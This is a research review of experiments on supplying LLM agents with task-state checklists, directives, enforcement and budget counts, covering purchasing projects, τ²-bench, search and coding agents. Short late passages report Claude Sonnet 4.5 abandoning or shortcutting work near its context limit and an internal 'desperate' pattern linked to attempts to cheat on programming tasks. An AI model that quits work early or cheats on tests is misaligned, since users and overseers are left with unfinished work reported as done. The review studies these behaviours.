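In one project, Qwen3-235B obtained an insurance certificate at turn 15 and booked it under work order #W1941. At turn 20 the user mentioned the delivery insurance again and gave a new work order number, without asking for anything to be redone. The agent should have confirmed the earlier booking and done nothing else.

With only the transcript, the agent booked the step again. With the checklist, it acknowledged that the step was "already marked DONE in the checklist" but still booked it again. With the directive, it pointed to the earlier work order and booked nothing.

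Zhang and colleagues also looked at the model's most likely reply at each of the 248 moments they had used to compare the bare fact with the directive. In 52 of these replies the agent repeated a booking, and 42 of those 52 never mentioned that the step was done. Instead, the agent named the step, confirmed that its prerequisites were complete, and booked it without checking whether it still needed doing.

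The agent's own earlier reply, a booking line, usually stopped it from repeating a step. The share of sampled replies that repeated the step rose from 21% to 36% when the researchers rewrote that reply as ordinary prose, and to 79% when they erased it. This is a very large effect on behaviour, but erasing the reply also removed the agent's main record of having done the step, which made repeating it hard to avoid.

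Some of the repeats are closer to formatting errors than to wrong decisions. When the user asked the agent to confirm that a step was done, Qwen3-235B booked it again in 91 of 248 cases. In 78 of those 91, it correctly said the step was complete, then wrote a new booking line as a kind of receipt. The smaller Qwen3.6-35B often did this even at ordinary trap turns.

A version with real tools removes this ambiguity, because the agent has to call a tool to carry out a step. The size of the instruction's effect also differs between the tool and text versions. The table shows the share of Qwen3-235B's replies that repeated the finished step in each version.

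| Added to the user's message | Booking by text | Booking by tool |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21% | 9% |
| The full checklist | 10% | 2% |
| One line reporting that the step is done | 10% | 1% |
| The directive, which also says not to redo it | 1% | 0% |

With tools, the fact alone accounts for nearly all of the improvement, compared with half without them. The tool figures start from a low rate and cover only 100 trap turns, but they suggest that much of the benefit of a directive's instruction comes from stopping the agent from writing a stray booking line.

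### A general rule, a displayed status and a directive

On ten-step projects without a checklist, Qwen3-235B's score rose from 27% to 38% when Zhang and colleagues added to the brief the rule that each step is performed once and also changed the schedule of requests. With the old brief on the new schedule, the model scored 30%, so the schedule added about 3 points and the rule about 8.

With the rule in place, directives added 46 points and the checklist added 17. An instruction calculated from the displayed information therefore had a larger effect than either that information or the general rule. Information doesn't always work better than instructions, since the checklist contains more facts than the directive but was less effective.

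The directive might have won for some other reason. It is short, and it identifies the step that the user means, which the checklist leaves the agent to work out. The researchers tested both explanations on the ten-step projects:

- Showing the checklist only on the current turn, instead of leaving every old copy in the conversation, made the input much shorter but gave 52% success, about the same as before.
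- Adding a line that named the requested step, with no instruction about it, lowered success to 34%.

Based on this evidence, the researchers attribute the directive's gain to its instruction. That seems mostly right, since the agent in the second test had the step's name and status and still did far worse than the 84% with directives. The same line raised the smaller model's score from 27% to 51% on fifteen-step projects, though directives raised it to 75%. The evidence still has a gap, because the agent had to look up the status in a list. The researchers did test a single line stating the relevant fact, but only at trap turns and not across whole projects.

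Position mattered as much for directives as for the checklist. When the researchers moved the directive from the user's message to the system prompt, the success rate fell from 84% to 39%, almost exactly the rate with no directive.

The ranking also depends on how the stray booking lines are scored. If codes that the agent quotes while declining a request are ignored, the ten-step results become 50% with the transcript, 79% with the checklist, 90% with directives and 98% with enforcement. The checklist then adds 29 points, and the further 11 from directives are no longer statistically significant. This lenient scoring is a better guide to what the agent had decided, but the strict scoring reflects the consequences correctly, since a harness that reads bookings from text would have placed those orders. Real tools remove this ambiguity, and with them the checklist added 28 points and directives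 another 34 (from 34% to 62% to 96%, with 50 projects per condition).

Reasoning changes how the rule compares with the checklist. The results for Qwen3-235B cover all four combinations in a two-by-two design, so we can calculate the main effects in the usual way. These effects include the small effect of the new schedule, which applied to the runs with the rule. Success is in percent and main effects are in percentage points.

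| Qwen3-235B | Neither | Rule only | Checklist only | Both | Main effect of rule | Main effect of checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps, no reasoning | 27 | 38 | 56 | 55 | 5 | 23 |
| 15 steps, no reasoning | 34 | 50 | 54 | 59 | 10.5 | 14.5 |
| 10 steps, reasoning | 29 | 80 | 63 | 80 | 34 | 17 |
| 15 steps, reasoning | 28 | 63 | 70 | 88 | 26.5 | 33.5 |

When agents used reasoning on ten-step projects, the written rule had twice the effect of the checklist, and the checklist added nothing once the rule was there. This is probably because a reasoning agent can work out the state of a short project from its history but can't deduce an unstated rule. Without the rule, repeating a finished step at the user's request isn't clearly a mistake. On longer projects the state is harder to work out, and the checklist regains a small lead.

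The best evidence for instructions comes from DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest model in the study. With reasoning, it succeeded on 16 of 32 projects without the rule and on all 32 with it. The schedule was the same in both cases, and neither included a checklist or directives. With so few projects, its true success rate with the rule could be as low as about 90%. Without reasoning, the rule raised the number of successes only from 4 to 11. Repeated steps fell from 22 to 5, but the agent still omitted 36 required steps, which the rule does nothing to prevent.

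### Records the agent writes itself

In another condition, the brief told the agent to keep its own ledger by writing a status line whenever a step changed. The harness showed the agent this ledger every turn in place of the checklist, and nobody checked it for errors. Qwen3-235B without reasoning succeeded on 70% of ten-step projects and 79% of fifteen-step ones, compared with 55% and 59% with the always-accurate checklist.

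Zhang and colleagues suggest that writing down a status affects the agent's behaviour more strongly than reading one. This would count against the idea that the benefit comes from the facts themselves, since the ledger was the less reliable record but gave the better results. However, the ledger comes with a standing instruction to maintain it, and writing status lines gives a model that doesn't otherwise reason a chance to think about the state. The ledger's lead also shrinks to two or three points under the lenient scoring (81% against 79%, and 80% against 77%). And in 44 of the 46 cases where the agent repeated a step on a trap turn, its own ledger already marked that step as done.

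Two memory systems, which search past exchanges and add relevant material to the current turn, provide stronger evidence that form matters. One returned the exchanges word for word and raised success on ten-step projects from 38% with the transcript alone to 67%. The other, Mem0, returned prose summaries and reached only 43%, which is not significantly better than the transcript alone. The agent never repeated a step when the word-for-word system had shown it that step's original receipt. With Mem0, it often repeated a step even though the summary named the step and gave its receipt number. Both systems supplied the fact that a step was done, but the agent's own booking line was much more effective than a summary.

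### When the harness is wrong

Directives and enforcement depend on the harness having an accurate record of the task's state. Zhang and colleagues measured this by introducing random errors into the records used in the enforcement condition: finished steps marked as unfinished, unfinished steps marked as done, and missing prerequisites. Success fell from 98% to 72% with an average of 0.8 errors per project, to 41% with about two, and to 6% with six or seven.

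Failure depended heavily on the kind of error. Among projects with exactly one error, all 12 failed when a step was wrongly marked as done, 7 of 14 failed when the record of a finished step was lost, and none of 16 failed when a prerequisite was lost. At the two lowest error rates, the researchers traced 56 omitted steps to the agent following wrong directives and 20 to the harness refusing correct bookings. They did not put errors into the checklist, so it isn't clear whether a model that often disregards an accurate checklist would disregard a false one as often.

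Misunderstood requests cause similar harm. In the main experiment the user's messages came from a small set of templates, and the matcher almost always identified the right step. The researchers then had another model rephrase the requests, for example by turning "place the main equipment order" into "the major equipment acquisition". The matcher now made a mistake in about 2% of cases. Its mistakes had these effects on fifteen-step projects, with 64 in each condition:

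| Qwen3-235B, no reasoning | Original wording | Rephrased requests |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 41% | 50% |
| Checklist | 62% | 61% |
| Directives | 92% | 58% |
| Enforcement | 100% | 78% |

The agent could understand the rephrased requests when it interpreted them itself. Directives overrode that correct reading with a wrong one, stated confidently, and lost their whole advantage over the checklist. This is an important limit on the headline results, because real users don't write from templates. A better matcher would help, and so would a directive that names the step the harness matched to the request, so that the agent could notice a mismatch.

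Enforcement also can't determine what the user wants. When a request could have meant either of two steps that were ready, the agent should have asked which one. Under enforcement, it instead booked one of them in 32 of 111 cases, which the harness didn't block because both were allowed.

### Airline bookings and other customer service

τ²-bench is a set of simulated customer-service tasks. In its airline tasks, the agent has a policy document in its prompt, but the booking tools carry out many actions that the policy forbids. That makes it a natural place to test enforcement outside the purchasing projects. Zhang and colleagues had the agent's model convert the policy into 16 rules and ran Qwen3-235B 100 times in each of four conditions.

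| Condition | Tasks completed correctly | Forbidden changes made |
|---|---|---|
| Policy document only | 39% | 26 |
| Relevant facts displayed with each record | 52% | 4 |
| A warning that the agent can override | 49% | 8 |
| Enforcement | 54% | 0 |

Enforcement gave the best result, but displaying the facts achieved 13 of enforcement's 15 points, and the three added conditions are too close to rank. Every agent already had the policy, so the display shows what facts add to a fixed set of instructions. However, the display also served partly as guidance. Alongside details such as the cabin and the age of the booking, it listed the actions the rules did not permit, which left an agent needing little further direction.

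Qwen3.6-35B did no better with enforcement than without it, at 75.5% and 73.0%. It rarely tried anything the rules could catch, and most of its mistakes were wrong details in permitted actions. Enforcement can only help with errors that the harness can recognise.

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) independently tested enforcement on the same airline tasks. Four short checks on proposed changes raised the success rate of GPT-4o mini, a small older model, from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain. GPT-5.2's rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but that test was not repeated. For GPT-4o mini, success rose by 19 points on tasks where a check blocked at least one action, and the 5-point rise on the others could be chance. One check, on whether a booking was eligible for cancellation, produced nearly all of the benefit. Another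 was right only 5% of the time when it blocked an action. The checks added little on retail tasks, where the tools already reject forbidden changes.

*LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) combines display with enforcement. Its harness stores every record the agent looks up, displays all of them before each reply, and checks proposed changes against them. This raised success for most combinations of model and task type, but the effects of display and enforcement usually can't be separated. The exception is a set of 20 telehealth tasks for which the researchers wrote no rules, so the harness only displayed the records. The sample is small, but single-run success rose for all three models, from 15.0% to 25.0% for Kimi K2.5, from 20.0% to 27.5% for GLM-5, and from 18.8% to 28.8% for MiniMax M2.5.

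On telecom tasks, the same three models did worse with the ledger. Kimi K2.5 fell from 90.8% to 76.5%. The customer can also change the account in these tasks, but the ledger updates only when the agent looks up a record again. Outdated information may therefore have caused the drop, though Uddin and colleagues don't test this.

### Counting finished work

Some harnesses correct actions as well as refusing them. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Push Your Agent*, asked agents to find a set number of distinct items, from 10 to 100, in a software repository. Agents often submitted the same item twice or stopped early. Refusing to let them finish early did not solve the problem alone, because they could spend the remaining steps on duplicates. A harness that also tracked submissions, removed duplicates and redirected repeated searches to new pages reached 69% to 78% success, with no duplicates.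 GPT-5.4 in an ordinary harness reached 17% or 31%, depending on the software behind it.

This is good evidence for keeping progress outside the model, but weak evidence that progress information improves an agent's decisions, because the harness corrected many of the bad decisions. Claude Code and Codex CLI, which are full commercial agents, had the same difficulty. They completed many of the tasks with a target of 50 items, but only 3 of 9 in each condition when the target was 100.

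### Acting at the right moment

In all these tasks, the harness can look up whether an action is allowed. Other tasks require the agent to recognise the right moment to act, as when someone has promised to pass on a message the next time they see a neighbour. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) simulates a week of 80 steps built around such promises. Some fall due when a certain event appears in the story. Others depend on a clock or on sources such as email, which the agent sees only if it checks them.

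Their score, Set-F1, penalises both missed actions and mistaken ones:

$$\text{Set-F1} = \frac{2TP}{2TP + FP + FN}$$

$TP$ is the number of due actions the agent took, $FP$ the number of actions it took that weren't due, and $FN$ the number of due actions it missed. An agent that takes 50 due actions, misses 31 and takes 10 that weren't due scores 100/141, or about 71%.

Letting agents keep their own to-do list raised the average score across eight models only slightly, from 60.0% to 62.8%. It helped six models and hurt two, including Mistral Large, which fell from 75.3% to 66.7%. Reminders to check the hidden sources worked best when the agent could choose whether to have them, with an average score of 65.1%. Automatic reminders every 30 simulated minutes lowered the average to 57.8%, as agents took many more actions that weren't due.

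Zhang and colleagues ran their own conditions on the same week and enforced state in two ways. One version blocked any action that the matcher didn't classify as due, and the other blocked only actions recorded as done or cancelled. The scores are averages over four runs.

| Condition | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 67% | 63% |
| Agent's own list | 71% | 66% |
| Checklist | 77% | 72% |
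| Directives | 71% | 72% |
| Enforcement of the matcher's judgement | 70% | 55% |
| Enforcement of recorded status only | 72% | 66% |

The checklist did best for the larger model and tied with directives for the smaller one. It also beat the agent's own list, reversing the result from the purchasing projects. The checklist shows the condition each promise depends on, and agents that could see those conditions mostly stopped acting when none of them held. With Qwen3-235B, false alarms fell from about eight per run to one. But all the runs use the same week, so a different set of promises might change the ranking.

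Enforcement failed here because the harness had to determine when something was due, and did so less accurately than the agent. With the smaller model, the harness refused about 22 actions per run, 17 of which were correct.

The checklist did not make the agents check the clock or their email, and they kept missing promises that depended on those checks. When Qwen3-235B received directives pointing out that it had promises pending and had not checked, its checks rose from 28 to 62 per run. The share of promises it missed fell from 42% to 25%, the lowest in any condition. However, false alarms doubled, because the agent acted on nearly everything the matcher flagged and the matcher was wrong more than a quarter of the time.

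## Remaining budget and context window

Whether an agent should keep working depends on how much budget it has left and how much the rest of the task will need. An agent with 20 searches left should keep looking if the answer is probably five searches away, but should settle for its best guess if the answer is probably 50 away. A harness can count and display the remaining budget exactly, but the amount the task still needs is always an estimate. Two experiments on displaying the remaining budget seem to contradict each other, since one found gains on every test and the other found no effect.

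### Google's Budget Tracker

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, mainly studied search agents, which answer hard factual questions using one tool that queries a search engine and another that opens web pages. Each agent had a budget of 100 uses per tool, and the harness ended the run if either budget ran out. The baseline agent had the same limits but received no information about them. Budget Tracker, a small addition to the harness, inserts a few lines after every tool result giving the number of searches and page visits used and remaining.

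Accuracy rose with the tracker for all three models on all three sets of questions. The figures are percentages without and with the tracker, averaged over three runs.

| Model | BrowseComp (persistent web research) | BrowseComp-ZH (the same in Chinese) | HLE-Search (expert questions that need a search) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.6 → 14.6 | 31.5 → 32.9 | 20.5 → 21.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.7 → 10.7 | 26.5 → 28.7 | 14.7 → 17.3 |
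| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.2 → 14.0 | 29.1 → 31.1 | 20.5 → 23.0 |

Several of these gains are about as large as the variation between runs, but nine improvements out of nine are unlikely to be luck.

The baseline agents' main problem was stopping early. Gemini 2.5 Pro made 14 searches on average when allowed 100, almost the same as when allowed 30. It stopped once it had a plausible answer or got stuck, so a larger budget made little difference.

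The tracker also helped the agent do more with a small budget. With the tracker and only 10 uses per tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 12.8% on BrowseComp, about the same as the 12.6% it scored without the tracker and with 100 uses per tool. It also made 40% fewer searches and cost 31% less per question. Without the tracker, the agent scored 10.3% with the same budget of 10. At that budget, the tracker raised the cost per question from 5.2 to 6.8 cents and nearly doubled the number of page visits, so some of the gain may come from using more of the budget rather than using it better.

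The display isn't the only thing that Budget Tracker adds. The opening prompt also contains a guide to spending:

| Budget remaining | Searches per round | Pages per round |
|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | 3 to 5, on varied queries | Up to 2 or 3 |
| 30% to 70% | 2 or 3, more precise | 1 or 2 |
| 10% to 30% | 1, tightly focused | At most 1 |
| Under 10% | 1 search or page visit in total, only if essential | |

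Liu and colleagues attribute the gains to agents with the tracker exploring broadly when the budget is large and searching precisely when it is small, and they illustrate this with individual runs. But the guide tells agents to do exactly that, so the agents may simply be following instructions. The appendix contains no ablation that separates the count from the guide, and none that tests stating the limit only once, at the start. The guide also depends on the count, because an agent can't apply a rule for "10% to 30% remaining" unless it knows what remains. The experiment therefore shows that the combination of count and guide works, but not how much of the gain comes from the information.

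The same team built a larger system called BATS on top of the tracker. It adds a planning checklist and a verification step, which decides whether to accept an answer, continue on the same path or try a different one. BATS raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on BrowseComp to 24.6%, but it used most of its budget and cost about $1.10 per question, compared with 10 cents for the baseline. In a fairer comparison, BATS also beat a baseline that had the same budget, made repeated attempts and took a majority vote. A version of BATS that stops at its first verified answer scored 18.7%, and removing both planning and verification lowered that to 14.6%, the same score as the tracker alone. No version of BATS ran without the tracker, so these results don't isolate the effect of the count either.

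Some of the benefits may have little to do with scarcity. In the retail tasks of τ²-bench, Gemini 2.5 Flash used about seven tool calls per task with a limit of 50. Its success rate still rose from 59.0% to 63.2% with the tracker, although a gain of that size on 114 tasks could be chance. If the gain is real, the likely cause is the encouragement in the added text, since the agent was never close to running out of calls.

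### Ramp's token counter

In *Coding agents ignore their own budgets*, Ramp Labs, the research group at the spending-management software company Ramp, gave GPT-5.4 real software bugs to fix and a budget of 50,000 tokens per task. The agent's prompt contained a live counter: "You have used 11,431 of your 50,000 token budget. 38,569 remaining." The prompt also warned that exceeding the budget would stop the run and fail the task.

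In more than 14,000 messages from several families of models, no agent referred to the budget. Success rates, average spending and the number of turns didn't change meaningfully. Ramp Labs then told the agents that their grade would fall as they used more tokens, which also had no visible effect. Finally, the agents received a tool for requesting more budget but never used it in over 5,000 turns.

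The lack of references to the budget is weak evidence by itself, because an agent can finish sooner because of its budget without mentioning it. The unchanged spending is better evidence, but Ramp Labs doesn't publish the success rates or spending figures for these tests, so we can't tell how large an effect it could have missed. It also has a commercial interest in its conclusion that spending control belongs in a separate system, since the company sells one.

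### Why the results differ

Liu and colleagues also tested Budget Tracker on coding, with the same harness (mini-swe-agent) and benchmark (SWE-bench Verified) that Ramp Labs used, so the difference between searching the web and writing code may not explain the disagreement.

| | Liu and colleagues | Ramp Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | GPT-5.4, with checks on other models |
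| Budget | 50 or 70 tool calls | 50,000 tokens |
| Advice on how to spend | Yes | No |
| Result | 36.8% → 55.4% of tasks solved with 50 calls, 63.0% → 70.0% with 70 | No meaningful change |

The gain with 50 calls is far too large to be chance on 500 tasks. The baseline agent averaged 46 calls out of 50, so the harness probably cut many runs short. Giving the baseline ten more calls raised its score to 53.2%, still slightly below the score with the tracker and only 50 calls. Most likely, agents with the tracker submitted their repairs before the limit instead of losing them, which would also explain the smaller gain at 70 calls. Ramp's agents could have benefited in the same way, since their work also went unsubmitted if they ran out of tokens.

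The most plausible reason for the difference is the advice that came with the budget information. Ramp Labs told agents what would happen if they ran out, while Liu and colleagues also told them how to use the budget at each level. A percentage is easier to act on when the prompt converts it into a number of actions.

Whether the harness reports the budget in tool calls or tokens may also matter. A coding agent can tell that its next command will use one call, but it can't easily predict how many tokens its next stretch of reasoning will use or how long a file is. An agent with 8,000 tokens left may therefore be unable to tell whether it has enough for another test run.

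A difference between models could be part of the explanation, but not all of it if several families ignored Ramp's counter. The counter's position could also have contributed. Budget Tracker places its count directly after each tool result, whereas Ramp Labs says only that its counter was in the prompt. Position made a large difference to the checklists and directives in the purchasing projects.

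Budget Tracker improved results without the planning module in BATS, so Ramp Labs overstates the Google paper's findings when it cites them as evidence that visible budgets work only if an external system handles tracking and planning. The two studies are reasonably consistent if a budget count often has no effect alone but often helps when it comes with advice. A two-by-two test of the count and the advice on these coding tasks would check this, first with a budget in calls and then with one in tokens.

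### Deciding whether more spending is worthwhile

Since the agents never used the counter voluntarily, Ramp Labs made them choose between extending the budget and ending the run when they reached their token limit. Agents extended the budget 97% of the time when approval was the default and 79% of the time when the prompt presented the two options neutrally, even though the change in wording gave them no new facts about the work.

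Ramp Labs then gave the decision to a second model, the controller. Its input was the task, the tokens used, the files changed, and the tests and commands run, but not the coding agent's assessment of its own progress. Approving earned 1 point if the task would succeed with more budget and 0 if it would fail, while denying always earned half a point. The controller should therefore approve whenever success is more likely than not. The test used 100 runs that had reached their limit. Half of them would have succeeded with more budget, so guessing would be right about half the time.

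The table shows the percentage of correct decisions with different additions to the controller's prompt.

| Added information | GPT-5.4 Mini | GPT-5.4 | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 49 | 65 | 54 | 55 | 67 |
| About half of such runs succeed | 52 | 56 | 58 | 60 | 62 | 61 |
| This run's probability of success | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
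| A colleague's good advice | 98 | 84 | 100 | 98 | 64 | 90 |
| A colleague's bad advice | 6 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 52 | 34 |

Without additions, only Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7 clearly beat guessing. GPT-5.4 approved 58% of the runs that would have succeeded and 60% of those that would have failed, so it couldn't tell them apart. Ramp Labs reports these figures, but they don't support its explanation that the other four models were optimistic and approved in almost every case.

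The perfect scores in the third row show that a number can control behaviour completely, but this number already contained the answer, so the controller only had to check whether it was above one half. Ramp Labs derived the number from how each run ended, which a real harness cannot know during the run.

Bad advice lowered accuracy almost as much as good advice raised it. GPT-5.4 Mini went from 98% correct with good advice to 6% with bad advice, and a warning that the advice might be wrong helped only slightly. Opus 4.6 changed much less, partly because it approved most requests whatever the colleague recommended. A recommendation is closer to an instruction than to state information, so this experiment is little evidence that information influences controllers more than instructions do. It mainly shows that controllers follow whichever text settles the question. Ramp Labs does not report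 a test with false probabilities, so it is unclear whether the controllers would follow a wrong probability as readily as wrong advice.

Deciding when to use a tool is difficult even on short tasks. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave seven models questions that they could answer from memory or with a tool. In one set, GPT-5.5 searched the web for 32% of the questions and scored 0.85 out of 1, no better than when it never searched. Searching for the right 39%, chosen with hindsight, would have scored 0.94. GPT-5.5 searched about often enough, but mostly for the wrong questions, and showing it how many searches remained would not have fixed that. Wu and colleagues also report that models responded unevenly to information about costs and often exceeded budgets stated in the prompt.

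The researchers then trained a small classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether it needed help with a question. Using the classifier to allocate a limited number of searches gave modest gains for most models. When Gemma 3 27B could search for only 40% of the questions, its score rose from 0.67 to 0.71. So the models contained some useful information about when they needed help that they did not use in their decisions, and a harness with access to a model's internals could supply it.

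### Estimating what the rest of the task will cost

A display of the remaining budget would be much more useful to agents if they could predict their own spending. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this ability. They first let an agent attempt a task without a budget limit and recorded what it spent at each turn. Then they replayed the run up to each turn, added a summary of the spending so far, and asked the same model how much more it would need. The model had to give a lower and an upper bound or declare the task impossible.

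For runs that succeeded, the score for an interval from $L$ to $H$, when the true remaining cost is $R$, is

$$S = \mathbf{1}[L \le R \le H]\cdot\max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{H-L}{R}\right)$$

The first factor is 1 if the interval contains the true value and 0 otherwise. The second penalises wide intervals. If an agent needs 1,000 more tokens, an estimate of 800 to 1,100 scores 0.7. An estimate of 800 to 900 scores 0 because it misses the true value, and one of 500 to 1,500 scores 0 because it is too wide.

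Lin and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 Instant, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B. The tasks were a box-pushing puzzle, questions that require searching, software repair, and running a simulated warehouse with limits on money, time and space. On software repair, the models' cost intervals contained the true cost between 6.5% and 44.3% of the time. Every model underestimated the cost more often than it overestimated it on every task. Skill at a task correlated only weakly (about 0.35) with skill at estimating its cost. For example, Opus 4.7 solved the most software tasks, but GPT-5.2 Instant gave the most reliable intervals.

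The models were slow to recognise failure, even though the summary showed exactly how much of the budget they had used. In runs that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and their predictions changed mostly in the last fifth of the run. An accurate count of the budget used evidently doesn't give a model a good sense of how much work remains, which helps explain why an agent might ignore Ramp's counter.

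The estimates are still good enough for a harness to use. Stopping each run the first time the model declared the task impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Opus 4.7 was the most cautious about giving up. GPT-5.2 Instant was the least cautious, so it saved the most tokens but also abandoned the most runs that would have succeeded. These figures come from replaying finished runs, so they don't show how an agent would behave if it received its own estimates while working.

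Training helps with part of the problem. Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on the box-pushing puzzle by showing it examples of correct estimates. Its accuracy at predicting success or failure rose from 25.5% to about 90%. Estimating how much budget it would need was harder. After further training with rewards, its intervals contained the amount actually needed 47% of the time, up from 10.5%. Models trained on one task also earned only 17% to 36% as much reward on other tasks.

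### Training agents to act on the count

In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (October 2026), Lamb, Golinski and colleagues trained agents to keep to a budget, which is different from estimating one. They used two small models, Qwen3.5 4B and 9B, mainly on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to carry out requests in simulated apps. At every turn, the harness gave the agent its total and remaining budget in tokens, calls to the apps, or steps (turns taken by the agent).

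All the agents received this information, including the original models and a version that Lamb and colleagues trained only to complete tasks. The information had little effect without suitable training. The original 9B model finished 37% of tasks within a budget of 36 steps, and the original 4B model finished 19%. Training on task success alone raised these figures, but the resulting agents used about the same amount whether the stated budget was large or small.

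The other agents also paid a price for overspending during training. Let $R$ be 1 for a completed task and 0 for a failure, $C$ the amount spent and $B$ the budget. The simplest of these rules, called Gate, gives the reward

$$\text{reward} = \begin{cases} R & \text{if } C \le B \\ 0 & \text{if } C > B \end{cases}$$

With a budget of 20 steps, an agent that completes a task in 18 gets 1 point, and one that takes 25 gets nothing. A stricter rule, Gate-Neg, gives −1 for exceeding the budget at all, so an agent scores higher if it fails within the budget than if it completes the task after exceeding it.

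Agents trained with the better rules finished more tasks within budget, exceeded their budgets less often, and generally spent more when they had more steps or tokens. They also handled budgets not seen in training and an unfamiliar set of personal-assistant tasks. Gate-Neg generally led to the fewest violations, but its success rate within budget averaged 6.0 percentage points below that of the best rule at each budget, compared with 3.3 for Gate. Gate-Neg may have fallen further behind because agents trained with it gave up too readily near the limit. A rule that penalises both how often an agent overspends and by how much had the smallest gap, 2.9 points.

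The effect of training is clearest in how many app calls the agents made per step. Every agent had the same kind of step count, and every prompt recommended making several calls in one step, which saves steps. The 9B agent trained only on task success made about one call per step at every budget. Three of the agents that had also trained on budgets adjusted to the number of steps they had, making about 1.9 calls per step when they had 10 steps and 1.5 to 1.6 when they had 32.

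Lamb and colleagues conclude that putting a budget in the prompt isn't enough to make an agent respect it. The evidence supports this well for the two models tested, though they are much smaller than the ones in commercial agents. Every agent received the count, so the comparison measures what training adds to the information, not what the information contributes by itself. It also suggests that one reason for the mixed results elsewhere is that models can respond very differently to the same number if only some of them have learned that it has consequences.

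### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the end of the context window

An agent can also respond too strongly to a shrinking budget. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 with a feature called context awareness, which it announced in *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform*. The feature gave the model the size of its context window at the start of a conversation and the running token count after each tool call. Anthropic compared a model without this information to a contestant on a cooking show without a clock. Its documentation said it had trained the model to use the count precisely and to keep working until the very end.

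The company Cognition saw almost the opposite in Devin, its coding agent. *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that the model began to summarise its progress and finish tasks quickly as it approached its context limit. It also took shortcuts or left work incomplete when it estimated that little space was left, even if there was plenty. Cognition named this behaviour "context anxiety", which describes how the agent acted and isn't evidence that it felt anything.

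Cognition first told the model at the start of the conversation not to finish early. This was not enough, so it added reminders at both the beginning and the end of the prompt. It then found what it called an "unexpected trick": switching on a test version of the model with a window of 1 million tokens but never using more than 200,000. With this setting, the model stopped taking shortcuts and behaved normally.

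Anthropic's documentation from the period suggests why this might have worked. The count of remaining tokens was based on the window's size, so an agent that had used 150,000 tokens of a 200,000-token window would see 50,000 remaining. With the larger window, it would see 850,000, although Cognition would still stop at 200,000, leaving the same 50,000 usable.

This is one of the better examples for the claim that information matters more than instructions, because developers tried both on the same problem and changing the information seems to have taken less effort. But Cognition's engineering report gives no counts of how often the model stopped early under each remedy, and the reminders also worked to some extent once they were in the right places. The information that helped was also misleading, so the harness had to manage the real limit for an agent that was no longer preparing for it.

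The displayed count may not have been the only cause. Cognition found that Sonnet 4.5 consistently underestimated its remaining tokens while giving very precise figures, but doesn't explain why a model that receives an exact count would do this. In a later post on harness design, Anthropic confirms that Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish early and reports that summarising the conversation did not fully solve the problem. Summarising frees up space, so an agent that responded only to the remaining space should have improved. Anthropic had to end the session and start a new agent with a handover note. It doesn't report what the counter showed after a summary, so we can't rule out the counter as the cause.

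A small independent test found that telling Sonnet 4.5 about a tight limit can be harmless. Wondering About AI's *Does Claude get desperate when it's running out of tokens?* describes 250 calls to the model on five tasks, including debugging and writing code from a specification. Some prompts told the model that it had about 500 tokens left and should be efficient, though this limit wasn't enforced. All its answers were correct with and without this message, and on a planning task the message reduced the ratio of planning to code by 35%. When the test instead imposed a 250-token limit without telling the model, 82% of the answers were cut off and only 56% met the requirements.

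Wondering About AI compares these results with Anthropic's April 2026 finding of a pattern of internal activity in Sonnet 4.5 that it labelled "desperate". The pattern appeared when the model was using up its token budget, and artificially strengthening it led to shortcuts and attempts to cheat on programming tasks. This might explain what Cognition saw. However, Wondering About AI tested single answers rather than an agent at work, and its message combined a fact with an instruction to be efficient. A limit stated at the outset also gives the model a chance to plan a shorter answer, whereas an agent's remaining budget may fall over hours of work.

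### Budget information in newer Claude models

Anthropic reports that the next model it used in this harness, Claude Opus 4.5, largely no longer finished early. Anthropic therefore removed the fresh starts and let one agent work through the whole project, with automatic summaries when the conversation grew long. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* gives this as an example of how a harness can still correct for a weakness that newer models no longer have.

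According to Anthropic's current documentation, only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 receive the automatic count, so Opus 4.5 was probably working without it. The improvement could therefore have come from the new model, the missing count or both. Testing Opus 4.5 with the count added would separate these two effects, but Anthropic doesn't report such a test. Anthropic has since retired Sonnet 4.5 from its own platforms, which makes the original behaviour harder to study.

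Most of Anthropic's 2026 models support a different kind of countdown, which developers have to switch on. According to Anthropic's *Task budgets*, the developer chooses how many tokens the agent should use on a request, with a minimum of 20,000, and the model then receives a running count of the tokens left. Supported models include Opus 4.7, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, but not Sonnet 5 or Opus 4.6.

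The count covers new text only, even though the harness sends the whole conversation again with every call. The documentation gives an example of a security check with a budget of 100,000 tokens:

| Call | New text from tools | Text the model writes | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5,000 | 95,000 |
| 2 | 2,800 | 4,000 | 88,200 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 6,000 | 81,000 |

An agent that ignores the remaining space in its context window will eventually hit a technical limit. A task budget is the number of tokens the developer would like the agent to use, and the agent can exceed it. Anthropic calls it a "soft hint" and recommends a separate hard limit on output for anyone who needs one. When "30,000 tokens remaining" refers to a task budget, it is therefore also a request to finish within that amount, much like a directive.

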